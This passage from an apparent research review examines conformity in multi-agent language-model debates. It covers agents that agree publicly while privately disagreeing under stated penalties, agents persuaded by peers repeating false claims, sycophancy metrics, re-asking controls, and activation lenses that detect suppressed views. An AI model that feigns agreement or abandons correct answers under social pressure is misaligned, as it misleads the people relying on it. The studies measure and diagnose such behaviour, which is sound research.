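This could explain why models with higher belief errors tended to shift less often from the right answer to the target. If misjudging colleagues caused agents to go along with them, these models should have shifted more often. Gemini-3.5-Flash had the highest belief error, at 77.1%, but made this shift in only 11.2% of decisions. Qwen-2.5-7B had the lowest, at 55.6%, and made it in 42.2%. The rank correlation across the nine models is about −0.6, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). With only nine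 models, that could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that false beliefs about colleagues cause the shift. By contrast, among the three models in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, misperception rose along with conformity, though their opinions came from the prompt.

The totals for individual models are more informative than the correlation. Qwen-2.5-7B chose the target in 59.4% of its public decisions but attributed it to its colleagues in only 43.8% of its estimates. In at least 15.6% of cases, it must have chosen the target without thinking that the others privately favoured it. Gemini-3.5-Flash attributed the target to its colleagues 65.8% of the time but chose it only 19.9% of the time. In at least 45.9% of cases, it thought the others favoured the target and publicly chose something else. Harvey's family, by contrast, publicly chose what they thought the others favoured.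 Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that their totals can't be used to tell whether a wrong estimate and a harmful shift occur in the same decision. Counting the decisions in which both occur would answer this without new runs.

Disclosure restored almost all of the lost accuracy for every model except Llama. Of the decisions that were right when agents worked alone but wrong after the comments, between 62.3% (Llama) and 100% (Mistral-Small) were right again after disclosure. Accuracy would recover in much the same way whether disclosure resolved an Abilene paradox or agents simply copied the disclosed answers. The other three agents had usually been right in private, so an agent that ignored the case and adopted their majority answer would be about as accurate as agents working alone. The last column of the table shows roughly that level of accuracy.

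The disclosure prompt also leaves out the agent's own private decision, so the agent is deciding again with more information, not returning to a view it had held back, or at least not to one recorded in its context. To separate copying from independent judgement, researchers could look at cases where an agent had been privately right and its three colleagues wrong, or disclose invented decisions that favour the wrong answer. Llama's overall accuracy fell from 59.8% to 56.1% after disclosure, so telling agents what the others think doesn't reliably help, even when the others are mostly right.

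### False answers that agents keep to themselves

Huang and colleagues recorded agents' hidden answers after each round of a live conversation, which PHANTOM-BENCH does not do. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. Depending on the run, none, one or three agents had instructions to keep arguing for a particular false answer. The others each got a profession, such as historian or teacher, and instructions to talk naturally. The experimenters ran six models on 143 questions, chosen so that a screening model often gave the right answer and almost never gave the false one unprompted.

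After every round, each ordinary agent answered the question privately in a separate call. The prompt contained the last five rounds and an instruction to use the agent's knowledge and the group's discussion. Another language model then labelled each private answer as true, false or unclear, and each public message as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false claim.

When no agent pushed the false answer, 0.6% of ordinary agents gave it in private at the end. That rose to 44.8% with one agent pushing it and 60.5% with three. Unusually, little of this appeared in the conversation. With three agents pushing the claim, ordinary agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of the turns after it had come up, but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. Those whose private answer was still right endorsed the false claim in just 2.3% of their turns. This is the opposite of compliance,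 because agents supported the group's false answer more in private than in public.

In one example, three agents insisted that the painter Jan van de Cappelle, who was born in Amsterdam, was born in Orchies. An ordinary agent called Grace privately answered Orchies before and after the second round. In the conversation, it only remarked on how many others had come across Amsterdam and asked about the discrepancy. The labelling model recorded this as a hedge.

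Huang and colleagues checked in several ways whether agents had changed their minds only after speaking, and found that this explains very little of the gap between private answers and public statements. Of the turns with a false private answer after the round, 87.7% already had one before it. They also examined agents that spoke first in a round, using their private answers from just before it, and agents that spoke last, using their private answers from just after it, so that no message came between the public statement and the private answer. First speakers had false private answers in 50.7% of turns and endorsed the claim in 19.8%. For last speakers, the figures were 49.8% and 22.0%.

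Agents told to use the discussion might only have been reporting its conclusion, so the experimenters returned to the saved conversations and asked each agent which answer it believed was correct. Agents repeated 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the truth in 9.1% of cases. Hiding which earlier messages were their own hardly changed the results, so they were not merely trying to be consistent with what they had said. When asked separately what the group had concluded, 13.7% named the false answer while giving the true one as their own. Agents can evidently distinguish the two questions, but they still gave most of the false answers when asked what they believed.

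### How much of this is really hidden?

An agent must answer the hidden question, but in the conversation it can ask a question or talk about something else. When an agent's private answer was false, its public message endorsed the claim 34.3% of the time, ignored it 36.6% of the time, hedged 21.2% of the time and rejected it 7.4% of the time. Only the rejections directly contradict the private answer, and they make up about 4% of all turns after the claim had come up. The opposite contradiction, endorsing the claim while privately giving the right answer, makes up about 1%. Agents in these conversations seldom contradicted their private answers in public, and mostly just didn't state them.

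Huang and colleagues argue that the free format can't be the whole explanation, because agents with the right private answer rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, so they could state a position when they had one. But an agent that disagrees with a repeated claim has something new to add. After three speakers have said Orchies, a fourth that agrees may not repeat it, because that would add nothing. A fairer comparison would require every agent to end its public message with an answer.

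The labels add some uncertainty too. A second model agreed with 87.5% of a sample of the private labels. Public messages are harder to classify, and the experimenters warn that implicit endorsements are easy to miss. Grace's message, for example, mentions "your point about Orchies being correct", which some readers would take as mild agreement. Missed endorsements would make the gap look larger than it is, though they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

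Agents that conceded in public were also more likely to change their private answers afterwards. Among agents that spoke first in a round and still had the right private answer, 27.8% of those that publicly endorsed the false claim gave the false answer in private after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that rejected it. Stating the claim might have helped convince them, or they might have endorsed it because they were already wavering. The experimenters say only a controlled intervention could settle this.

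The false answer also seemed to spread among the ordinary agents. An agent that didn't already hold it had a 9% chance of adopting it in the next round if no other ordinary agent privately held it, and a 66% chance if five or more did. Part of that increase may come from differences between questions, because when a model is unsure of a particular fact, many of its agents will tend to adopt the false answer in the same conversation, whether or not they influence one another.

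A single partner was enough to produce most of the private change. When the experimenters paired one ordinary agent with one that pushed the false claim, 45.6% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer, compared with 39.3% in groups of ten on the same questions. The effect of the group differed by model. For GPT-OSS-120B, 45.9% ended with the false answer in groups and 83.3% in pairs, while for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite the figures were 70.7% in groups and 46.7% in pairs. Starting with the correct answer was not much protection either. On one set of questions, GPT-OSS-120B and another model, HY3, each started with 85% of the answers correct. After discussion with three agents pushing false answers, GPT-OSS-120B had abandoned 80% of its correct answers and HY3 had abandoned 25%.

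### Panels that have to pool their evidence

In the hiring panels studied by Mansuri and colleagues, no agent is trying to mislead the others, unlike in the harsh test where a false claim is repeated for 16 rounds. Each panel has five agents, and every agent must publicly choose a candidate in each round. They are told that every positive finding counts equally and that the candidate with more of them is better. The task is difficult because of how the experimenters distributed the evidence.

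All five agents read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also hold two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so their evidence favours the weaker candidate by four findings to three, and they choose it. A well-informed agent holds four private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so its evidence favours the stronger candidate by five to four, and it chooses correctly. On a panel with one well-informed agent, the complete evidence favours the stronger candidate by 13 findings to 8, but the other four agents initially choose the weaker one. In each of three rounds, an agent may disclose one of its private findings.

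Conversion can happen here without any social pressure. Suppose two colleagues each disclose their finding for the weaker candidate. The well-informed agent then has five findings for the stronger candidate and six for the weaker. If it follows its instructions, it should change both its private and public answers to the weaker candidate, which is the wrong choice. Mansuri and colleagues found that models that reason before answering tended to share evidence for their own choice. When these models switched to the majority's answer, the evidence available to them usually supported the majority, and their private answers usually changed too.

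Public and private answers differed mainly for GPT-4o-mini, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, and when the prompt told agents to value agreement. The experimenters confirmed this with four models by replacing every agent's public answer with its private one. If agents had been hiding useful disagreement, this should have made discussion help the panel more. Discussion did help more for GPT-4o-mini, but the change made little difference for GPT-5.6 Luna, Ling-3.0-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, because their public and private answers already matched. When the experimenters instead made every agent state the majority's answer, nearly all the benefit of discussion disappeared.

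They also worked out how much withholding a panel can tolerate. As before, *c* is the withholding rate and *a* is the share of withheld rounds in which the private answer moves to the majority too. A further number, γ, is the net rate at which agents that state their own view and meet disagreement go on to correct their private answers. When nearly everyone is wrong, the small group that is right grows from round to round only if *c* stays below

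*c*\* = γ/(γ + *a*)

With γ at 0.6, the limit is close to 100% when *a* is close to zero, about 55% (0.6/1.1) when *a* is 0.5, and 40% when *a* is 0.9. In this model, then, agents that only comply do little lasting harm, because they still have the right answer and will sometimes say it. As more agents convert, fewer are left to dissent.

On the hiring task, discussion helped less the further the estimated withholding rate rose above the panel's own limit. The same held on two outside benchmarks, one of them medical, but the relation was unclear on a third that required combining facts from several documents. Switching off reasoning usually made agents less likely to convert, and all six models tested this way then gained more from discussion. The formula underestimates how often panels recover from a wrong majority because it does not account for new evidence. It also assumes that disagreement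 causes correction, but when Mansuri and colleagues shuffled the amount of disagreement in their records, they could confirm in only a minority of settings that agents changed their minds in proportion to disagreement.

### Why the gap runs in different directions

These experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | What the hidden question repeats | Stated cost of disagreeing | Public position | Usual result |
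|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, costly contexts | the role, its priorities and the public discussion | yes | a choice of two | agreement in public only |
| Mansuri and colleagues, no added instruction | the evidence and the others' last answers | none | a choice of candidate | the same in public and private, except for GPT-4o-mini |
| Mansuri and colleagues, told to value agreement | the same | yes | a choice of candidate | more agreement in public only |
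| Huang and colleagues, three agents pushing a falsehood | the last five rounds of conversation | none | free conversation | the false answer in private, often unspoken |

The best-supported explanation for agents agreeing only in public is that they were told disagreeing would have bad consequences. This created the gap between public and private answers in the workplace scenarios of Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, and an instruction that penalized contradiction had a similar effect on the hiring panels. The ordinary agents in the factual discussions had no such reason to feign agreement and almost never did.

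But a penalty for disagreeing openly can't explain why the agents' private answers changed. Those changes probably depend more on the kind of influence the agents faced. A senior colleague's power over someone's career gives that person a reason to support a promotion aloud, but it isn't evidence that the candidate is ready. When several speakers confidently name a painter's birthplace, their agreement is some evidence of where the painter was born, though poor evidence. The workplace scenarios mostly gave agents reasons to agree publicly, while the factual discussions gave them reasons to change their minds.

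The hidden prompts probably reinforced this difference. The junior agents in the workplace scenarios could recover their original doubts from the role description whenever they answered a confidential question. The ordinary agents in the factual discussions saw up to 50 recent messages, including 15 from the three agents pushing the false answer. Nothing in the prompt reminded them of their initial answers, so to answer correctly they had to rely on their knowledge of the fact despite all that text.

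The format of the public statement affects how large the gap between public and private answers looks, in either direction. When Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues removed the explicit decisions and compared only the free text of the public and confidential replies, a program classified the two as contradictory in 19.4% of turns in the costly contexts. The decisions had differed about twice as often. Free text can hide a disagreement that a forced choice would reveal, and in the factual discussions agents had to give an answer only in private.

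Huang and colleagues compare their result with minority influence in people, which tends to change private judgements more than public ones, as in Moscovici's blue-slide experiment. The agents pushing the false answer were a minority, three out of ten, but a single such agent changed private answers about as often when it was half of a pair, so its persuasiveness did not come from being outnumbered. Repetition seems a likelier cause, and it would also explain why five of the six models reached half of their final rate of false answers within one round.

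Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time. A fairly easy first step would be to require a one-line answer at the end of each public message in the factual discussions. If agents then gave the false answer about as often in public as in private, the reverse gap would be mostly unspoken agreement. If they kept giving the right answer in public, they would be hiding that they had been persuaded, which is much stranger and has no obvious motive. Penalizing agents in half of the conversations for contradicting the group would show whether the same agents could be pushed into the opposite gap on the same questions.

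## How much agreement in debate comes from peers

Most research on debate doesn't record agents' private answers. It compares their stated answers before and after a discussion, and often treats any movement towards the group as peer influence. But agents may agree because they would have agreed anyway, or because answering a second time produced a different answer. Before asking whether agreement is sincere, researchers need to know how much of it the other agents caused.

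### Lost accuracy as a sign of sycophancy

Debate sometimes makes a group less accurate, which some researchers take as a sign that agents are too agreeable. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had ten different groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They compared each group's majority vote before debate with its vote after two rounds. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0%, was on general knowledge in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. Many of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance.

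Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues see this as evidence of social influence. However, an agent that disagrees with all its peers is often facing a question it answers inconsistently, so it might have changed its answer if asked again alone.

They also tried to counteract sycophancy by telling agents to maximise a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases there were more of them. They conclude that sycophancy alone can't explain the failures. The result makes sense if agents treat their peers' answers as evidence, because following those answers could then seem like a way to maximise the payoff. The payoff instruction may also have little effect on these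 models.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) blame sycophancy more directly in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. They had pairs and trios of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B agents debate for five rounds, and looked at questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. Their *disagreement collapse rate* is the share of these debates that did not end with every agent choosing the right answer. On common-sense questions, it was 86.4% for two Llama agents and 49.4% for three.

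The rate includes debates that ended in disagreement, although its name suggests that an agent gave in, so two agents that never changed their answers would score 100%.

A second measure, how often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement, is closer to what the researchers want to study. Across the common-sense debates, it correlated at 0.90 with a sycophancy score that another model, GPT-5-mini, gave each agent after reading the conversation. But GPT-5-mini's instructions were to look for agents that had changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning. An agent that switches to a peer's wrong answer fits half of that description whatever its reason, so part of the correlation comes from the overlap between the two definitions.

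The persona experiment is more informative because it varies agreeableness directly, using eight system prompts that range from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". On common-sense questions, two debating Qwen agents scored 83.6% without personas, 82.0% when both were peacemakers, and 83.9% with the best combination of personas. Making both agents as agreeable as possible lowered their accuracy by 1.6 points, and even the best combination scored below a single Qwen agent, which got 85.5%. Excessive agreeableness therefore seems to explain only a small part of the accuracy this pair lost by debating, although prompts may not remove a tendency that comes from training. Personas mattered more in some other debates, where the best and worst combinations differed by up to 5.9 points.

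### Agreement with and without peers

Neither study measured how far agents would have converged without reading one another, but *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) did. Ten copies of a small model answered a difficult question and then revised their answers twice. In the debates, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and reasoning before revising. In the self-correction runs, each agent got the same kind of revision prompt but saw only its own previous answer. In a third set of runs, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone has an effect.

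The table shows the average percentage of agents that gave the group's most common answer at the end.

| Model | Questions | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 83.5 | 71.4 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics | 67.6 | 40.1 | 46.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | mathematics | 42.3 | 48.7 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | multiple choice | 90.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
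| Llama-3.1-8B | multiple choice | 79.6 | 62.1 | 64.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | multiple choice | 83.5 | 81.2 | 84.1 |

Qwen agents reached 90.1% agreement in debate, but they reached 81.7% without reading one another, so the higher figure alone is not strong evidence of conformity. Peers added between 8 and 21 percentage points of agreement for Qwen and Llama. They added none for Ministral, whose agents agreed less after debating mathematics than after working alone.

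The extra agreement did not make the groups more accurate. Voting after self-correction was more accurate than voting after debate in all six comparisons, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The accuracy gap was largest for Ministral on mathematics, where it scored 48.3% after self-correction and 20.7% after debate. Some of that gap may come from a limit of 350 tokens per answer. When Bertalanič and Fortuna used the same limit on the multiple-choice questions, 82% of Ministral's answers were invalid, mostly because its longer replies to peers were cut off.

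They attribute the high agreement to "sycophantic conformity", citing how often agents adopted the previous round's most common answer (up to 85.5% of the time). But this rate is 3 to 16 points below the final agreement in all six rows of the table, and it is generally high where agreement is high, so it seems to include agents that already held the common answer.

Their other main measure has a similar problem. They compare how often at least one agent has the right answer with how often the group's vote is right, and suggest that conformity makes groups discard correct answers. But a vote also discards correct minority answers even when no agent has influenced another. On the mathematics problems, Qwen and Llama groups lost more correct answers this way after self-correction (9.3 and 13.7 points) than after debate (5.7 and 9.3 points).

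### What a vote achieves without discussion

Early reports that debate helps may have credited discussion with gains that came from having several answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects in *Debate or Vote*, using seven benchmarks and five agents that all ran on the same small model. Averaged over the benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 72.1%, a majority vote on five first answers scored 76.9%, and the best of nine debate set-ups scored 73.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate beat the vote on a few benchmarks, such as medical questions with Qwen, but on average the vote accounted for all of the gain over a single agent.

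Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why discussion might not help. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answer correctly, which raises the weights to 6 and 4 and leaves the chance of being right at 60%. If four answer correctly, the chance rises to 70%, and if only two do, it falls to 50%. The average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, is 60%, and it stays at 60% after every later round. Mathematicians call a process like this a *martingale*.

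Agreement can still grow without agents becoming more accurate. Two agents that are each right 60% of the time give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). After one round of the example, accuracy has risen in some groups and fallen in others, and the average chance that two agents agree has risen to 54.4%. Luck in the early answers affects later ones, much as it does in a cascade.

The agents in this model count answers and ignore reasons. If real agents found correct arguments more persuasive than incorrect ones, their expected accuracy would rise with discussion, and the process would no longer be a martingale. Choi and colleagues applied this idea by giving correct answers more influence in the debate, which improved on ordinary debate. The argument therefore shows what happens when agents only count answers, but it can't establish that real agents do only that.

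### Asking again without peers

A vote on the first answers includes neither the discussion nor the second attempt that every debating agent gets. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates the two with a re-asking control. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on 1,048, of which 1,040 were usable. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each usable question.

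For every case, the experimenters made three separate calls that started from the same first answer. In one, the agent saw only its own answer. Another added the four peers' answers, and a third added those answers and the peers' reasoning. All three calls ended with the same request to reconsider the question.

Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of cases with no input from peers, 46.9% when they saw peers' bare answers, and 50.6% when they also saw peers' reasoning. In 55% of the cases where an agent changed its answer after seeing bare answers, it also changed its answer without peer input, though not always to the same one. A study that compared only first and later answers would attribute all the changes made after seeing bare answers to peers.

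The experimenters therefore count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when asked again alone, then switched to one of its peers' answers after seeing them. Agents kept their answers when asked again alone in 3,277 cases, and switched to a peer's answer in 960 of those (29.3%).

| What the agent did | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
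| Changed its answer alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Kept it alone, but adopted a peer's after seeing bare answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Kept it in both those calls, but adopted a peer's after reading reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Agents kept their answers in all three calls in 1,687 cases, and the other 143 fitted none of these patterns.

The 29.3% figure may still include changes that peers didn't cause. An agent that keeps its answer once might change it the next time, and a random change can land on an answer that a peer also gave. The experimenters used a temperature of 0, but on another set of hard questions, pairs of identical calls still disagreed 22% of the time. Asking the stable agents a second time without peers would show how many change anyway. But the definition also leaves out agents that changed alone and would have followed their peers too.

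The wording of the control also affects how many answers change. In a test on all the questions in that other set, 8.8% of answers changed when the prompt asked the agent to answer again, and 16.7% when it asked the agent to reconsider. The control is therefore fair only if it makes the same request as the prompts that include peers, as it did in the main experiment. The 37% comes only from questions on which the five copies disagreed, so it would be too high for questions in general.

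### Good and bad reasons to follow

Of the 960 agents that followed their peers' bare answers, more corrected a mistake than made a new one, and about a third swapped one wrong answer for another. Among agents that were wrong and had kept their answers when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, so following could not have corrected them. After adjusting for how many peers shared an agent's first answer, wrong agents with a correct peer adopted the right answer 33.1% of the time, while correct agents with a wrong peer gave up the right answer 24.4% of the time.

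Agents were much more likely to give up a right answer if no peer shared it. When all four peers disagreed with them, agents gave up the right answer in 68.4% of cases after seeing only the peers' answers, and in 95.9% after reading the peers' reasoning as well. When three of the four peers agreed with them, the rate was about 6% in both conditions. Wynn and colleagues had found a similar pattern, but these agents had all kept their answers when asked again without peers, which makes it less likely that they switched because they were unsure to begin with.

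Another test used messages from a scripted peer to see whether agents need a good reason to switch answers. It covered 500 cases, selected because GPT-4o seemed likely to switch. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer given without reasons 64.4% of the time, and 78.2% of the time when the answer came with generic text about how well it suited the question. A plausible but incorrect argument raised the rate to 87.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rates were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%, so the generic text made it less likely to switch, while the plausible argument made it more likely. The three kinds of message also differed in length, which may explain some of these differences.

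Reading one another's reasoning did not make the agents' group vote more accurate than reconsidering alone. Over all 4,900 questions, a vote on the first answers scored 76.2%. The vote scored 77.35% after agents reconsidered alone and the same after they read one another's reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning made the vote right on 107 more questions and wrong on 107 others. Individual agents did improve slightly on the disputed questions, from 42.2% to 45.9%.

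How much agents change alone depends heavily on the model. The last column below covers only agents that kept their answers alone.

| Model | Cases | Changed alone | Adopted a peer's bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 705 | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5,200 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 1,685 | 74.1% | 38.7% |

Qwen3-Plus changed its answer in 47.8% of cases when it saw its peers' answers, far less often than when it saw none. Seeing those answers made it steadier, but without the control, the 47.8% would look like an unusually suggestible model reacting to its peers. The control matters less for DeepSeek because its agents seldom changed their answers without seeing their peers'.

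The experimenters also tried to prevent harmful conformity. A statistical model predicted fairly well which agents would follow their peers, based on the agents' first answers and their confidence in them. In the fifth of cases with the highest predicted risk, the experimenters gave agents an extra instruction to check their own reasoning first and to change their answer only for a concrete reason. Changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, changes from wrong to right by 2.1, and changes between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy did not measurably improve. When the experimenters used the answer key to pick agents that were right and at high risk of following their peers, the same instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points. The instruction discourages agents from following others in general, so it only helps if somebody already knows which agents should keep their answers.

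### Strong agreement and unchanged answers

All of these studies use questions with a right answer, so an agent can change its mind because it has spotted a mistake. Qian instead used 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The debaters were three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or a mixed committee of Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. They first answered alone, then debated in groups of two or three.

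On each turn, an agent replied to another agent's message. In the same output, it rated its agreement with that message, chose an answer to the survey question and explained its position. The other agents saw only the reply. On friendly turns the agent was instructed to look for common ground, on hostile turns it was instructed to stress-test every position, and on neutral turns it received no instruction about tone.

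Qian analysed the debates in five layers: the agreement agents declared, the agreement their replies expressed, how their answers changed from turn to turn, the probabilities behind those answers, and the difference between first and last answers.

How often agents said they strongly agreed depended greatly on the tone of their instructions. Depending on the committee, they strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. With no instruction, they still strongly agreed in most replies (64.7% to 92.4%). Under hostile instructions, copies of one model mostly agreed with reservations, while mixed committees more often leaned towards disagreement. Agents strongly disagreed in only 9 of 7,797 replies.

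The replies mostly matched these ratings. A model from another developer read them without seeing the ratings or the instructions, and gave the same rating in 82% to 92% of cases. When it differed from an agent that had rated its own reply as agreeing with reservations, it usually rated the reply as strong agreement. The tone instructions had therefore changed what agents wrote to one another as well as how they rated it.

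Their answers hardly changed. The table covers debates between two agents. Its last column shows what happened when an agent strongly agreed with a message that had leaned towards disagreeing with that agent.

| Committee | Turns on which agents switched answers | Switches after strongly agreeing with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 4.1% | 16 of 16 |
| Same family | 5.2% | 19 of 19 |
| Mixed | 4.8% | 11 of 20 |

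When both agents strongly agreed with each other's messages, they switched answers on fewer than 1% of turns, probably because they had usually chosen the same answer from the start. Most strong agreement, then, evidently involved neither compliance nor conversion.

The nine agents in mixed committees that strongly agreed with a critic but kept their answers look more like Harvey's family, although they had rated the critic's message rather than the answer to the survey question. In one debate about university education, Terra strongly agreed with Inkling while disputing two of its reasons, and both had completely disagreed with the survey statement from the start. An agent may also sincerely accept criticism of its reasoning and see no need to change its answer. Checking whether each of the nine critics had chosen a different answer from the agent that agreed with it would narrow down the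 cases that need another explanation.

For Qwen and Inkling, Qian could also read the probability of each answer. Across later turns, the probability of the answer an agent already held rose slightly, from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling. After a critical message, it rose 3.0 points for Qwen and fell 1.3 points for Inkling. These high probabilities may be a poor measure of how firm the opinion was to begin with. Qwen assigned a probability of 45.9% to the answer it later held when it saw only the question, and 93.0% once the prompt included the opening answers, including its own.

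Agents' support for their own earlier reasoning was less stable. The program showed an agent either the peer's real argument or filler of about the same length, then asked it to rate its agreement with its own earlier position on a seven-point scale. The filler serves the same purpose as a re-asking control, because only the content of the message differs. When both agents leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's averages were 6.97 and 6.84. The models answered these extra questions with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so their ratings might have differed in the debate itself.

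Agents ended whole debates with the answer they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In a further test with the mixed pairs, one agent was secretly instructed to oppose the message it was answering. Its partner then leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7% in the ordinary debates, but switched answers only slightly more often (7.7% against 6.4%).

How often agents change their answers depends on the setup. GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers with no peers, while Qian's agents changed about 5% of theirs in the middle of an argument. GPT-4o was answering hard questions on which its copies already disagreed, and its prompt asked it to reconsider while showing only the letter of its earlier answer. Qian's agents saw their full opening statements and were told not to change position merely because they had to report it.

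### What each kind of change can prove

A changed answer on its own shows only that the agent responds differently to a longer prompt. A re-asking control can link such changes to peers, but more reliably for a group of agents than for a single agent, which might have changed its answer by chance.

A control without peers still can't distinguish compliance from conversion. The prompts in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* mention no audience for the new answer, so agents that adopted a peer's answer had no obvious reason to pretend. That makes conversion more likely, but the paper does not compare public answers with hidden ones. Measuring both the effect of peers and the difference between public and hidden answers would require four kinds of call: public and hidden, each with and without peers. Suppose that with peers, agents change their answers in 50% of public calls and 45% of hidden ones,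 and that without peers they change them in 37% of both. On average, peers would then account for 13 percentage points of the public change, of which 8 would also appear in private and 5 only in public.

A declaration of agreement is weaker evidence of what an agent would choose. An instruction about tone can produce or remove it without changing the choice, and two agents that agreed from the start will also declare it. It is more informative when the agent is answering a critic, as the switches in Qian's debates show. Even there, the unshared answer is not an independent check on the public reply, because agents produced both in one output and were instructed to make the answer "consistent with the reasoning expressed in your reply". An agent that agreed aloud but kept its own view would have broken that rule, so the near absence of such cases can't show that agents in debate don't do this.

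## Evidence from the model's internal activations

An agent's private answer is still text that the model writes, and the wording of the question can affect it. So some researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes, just before it answers. If these still reflect the agent's original view while it writes the majority's answer, they suggest that it disagrees, without anyone having to ask it. Researchers outside the companies that own the strongest models can do this only with models whose weights are public.

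### Reading a model partway through

For each token it reads, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and it updates this list in a series of layers. If *x* is the list on entering a layer, then

*x*(next) = *x* + attention(*x*) + MLP(*x*)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information already in the list. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix *W* to score how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.

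The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that last step early. If *h* is the residual stream at some middle layer,

logit lens = softmax[*W* · norm(*h*)]

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The result shows which token the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The method works badly when middle layers store information in a different format from the final layer.

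Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, added a translation step to create the *Jacobian lens*:

Jacobian lens = softmax[*W* · norm(*Jh*)], where *J* = average of ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*

The derivative measures how a small change at the middle layer affects the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand text samples, and over the current and later positions in each. The average, *J*, therefore captures what a state generally disposes the model to say, now or later.

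Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, the last layer treated them as the scores for "Rome" and "Spain", and the later layers usually swapped them. The logit lens would decode a middle-layer state of (5, 0) as "Rome". The Jacobian lens would swap the numbers first and decode the state as "Spain".

The lens applies one fixed translation, which only approximates what the model's layers do. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the lens as a linear approximation of the later layers and analyses its bias. The basic version also covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

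### A country that nobody mentions

In *Silent Dissent*, Ziang Ni and Peng Zou used both lenses on agents facing scripted peers. In their example, an agent must name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer Madrid, it has to work out that the church is in Spain, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. Ni and Zou call this unstated step the *bridge*.

In Ni and Zou's experiment, an agent first answers alone. Three peers then all say Rome, and a moderator asks the agent to answer again. Ni and Zou read the residual stream at the last token before the new answer. If the agent answers Rome while "Spain" still ranks high in the lens output, they call the agent a *silent dissenter*.

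"Spain" might rank high in any question about capitals, so they compare it with a control country taken from another question of the same kind. They check at several layers whether each country is among the lens's top 100 tokens, out of at least 128,000. The retention score is the share of layers where the original country is in the top 100, minus the same share for the control. If Spain is in the top 100 at six of eight layers and the control at one, the score is 6/8 − 1/8, or 0.625.

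Ni and Zou ran this on four models. For each model, they registered the layers and hypotheses before collecting its test data. In the last two columns below, the words "(answer submitted)" replace the agent's earlier answer.

| Model | Gave in | Retention, Jacobian lens | Retention, logit lens | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Retention, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.43 |
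| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71% | 0.25 |

When agents that gave in could see their earlier answers, they clearly retained the bridge in three models but only barely in Llama. These agents could have worked backwards to the bridge from "Madrid" in their own earlier answers. When those answers were hidden, they had to work out the bridge from the question, and agents in all four models did so.

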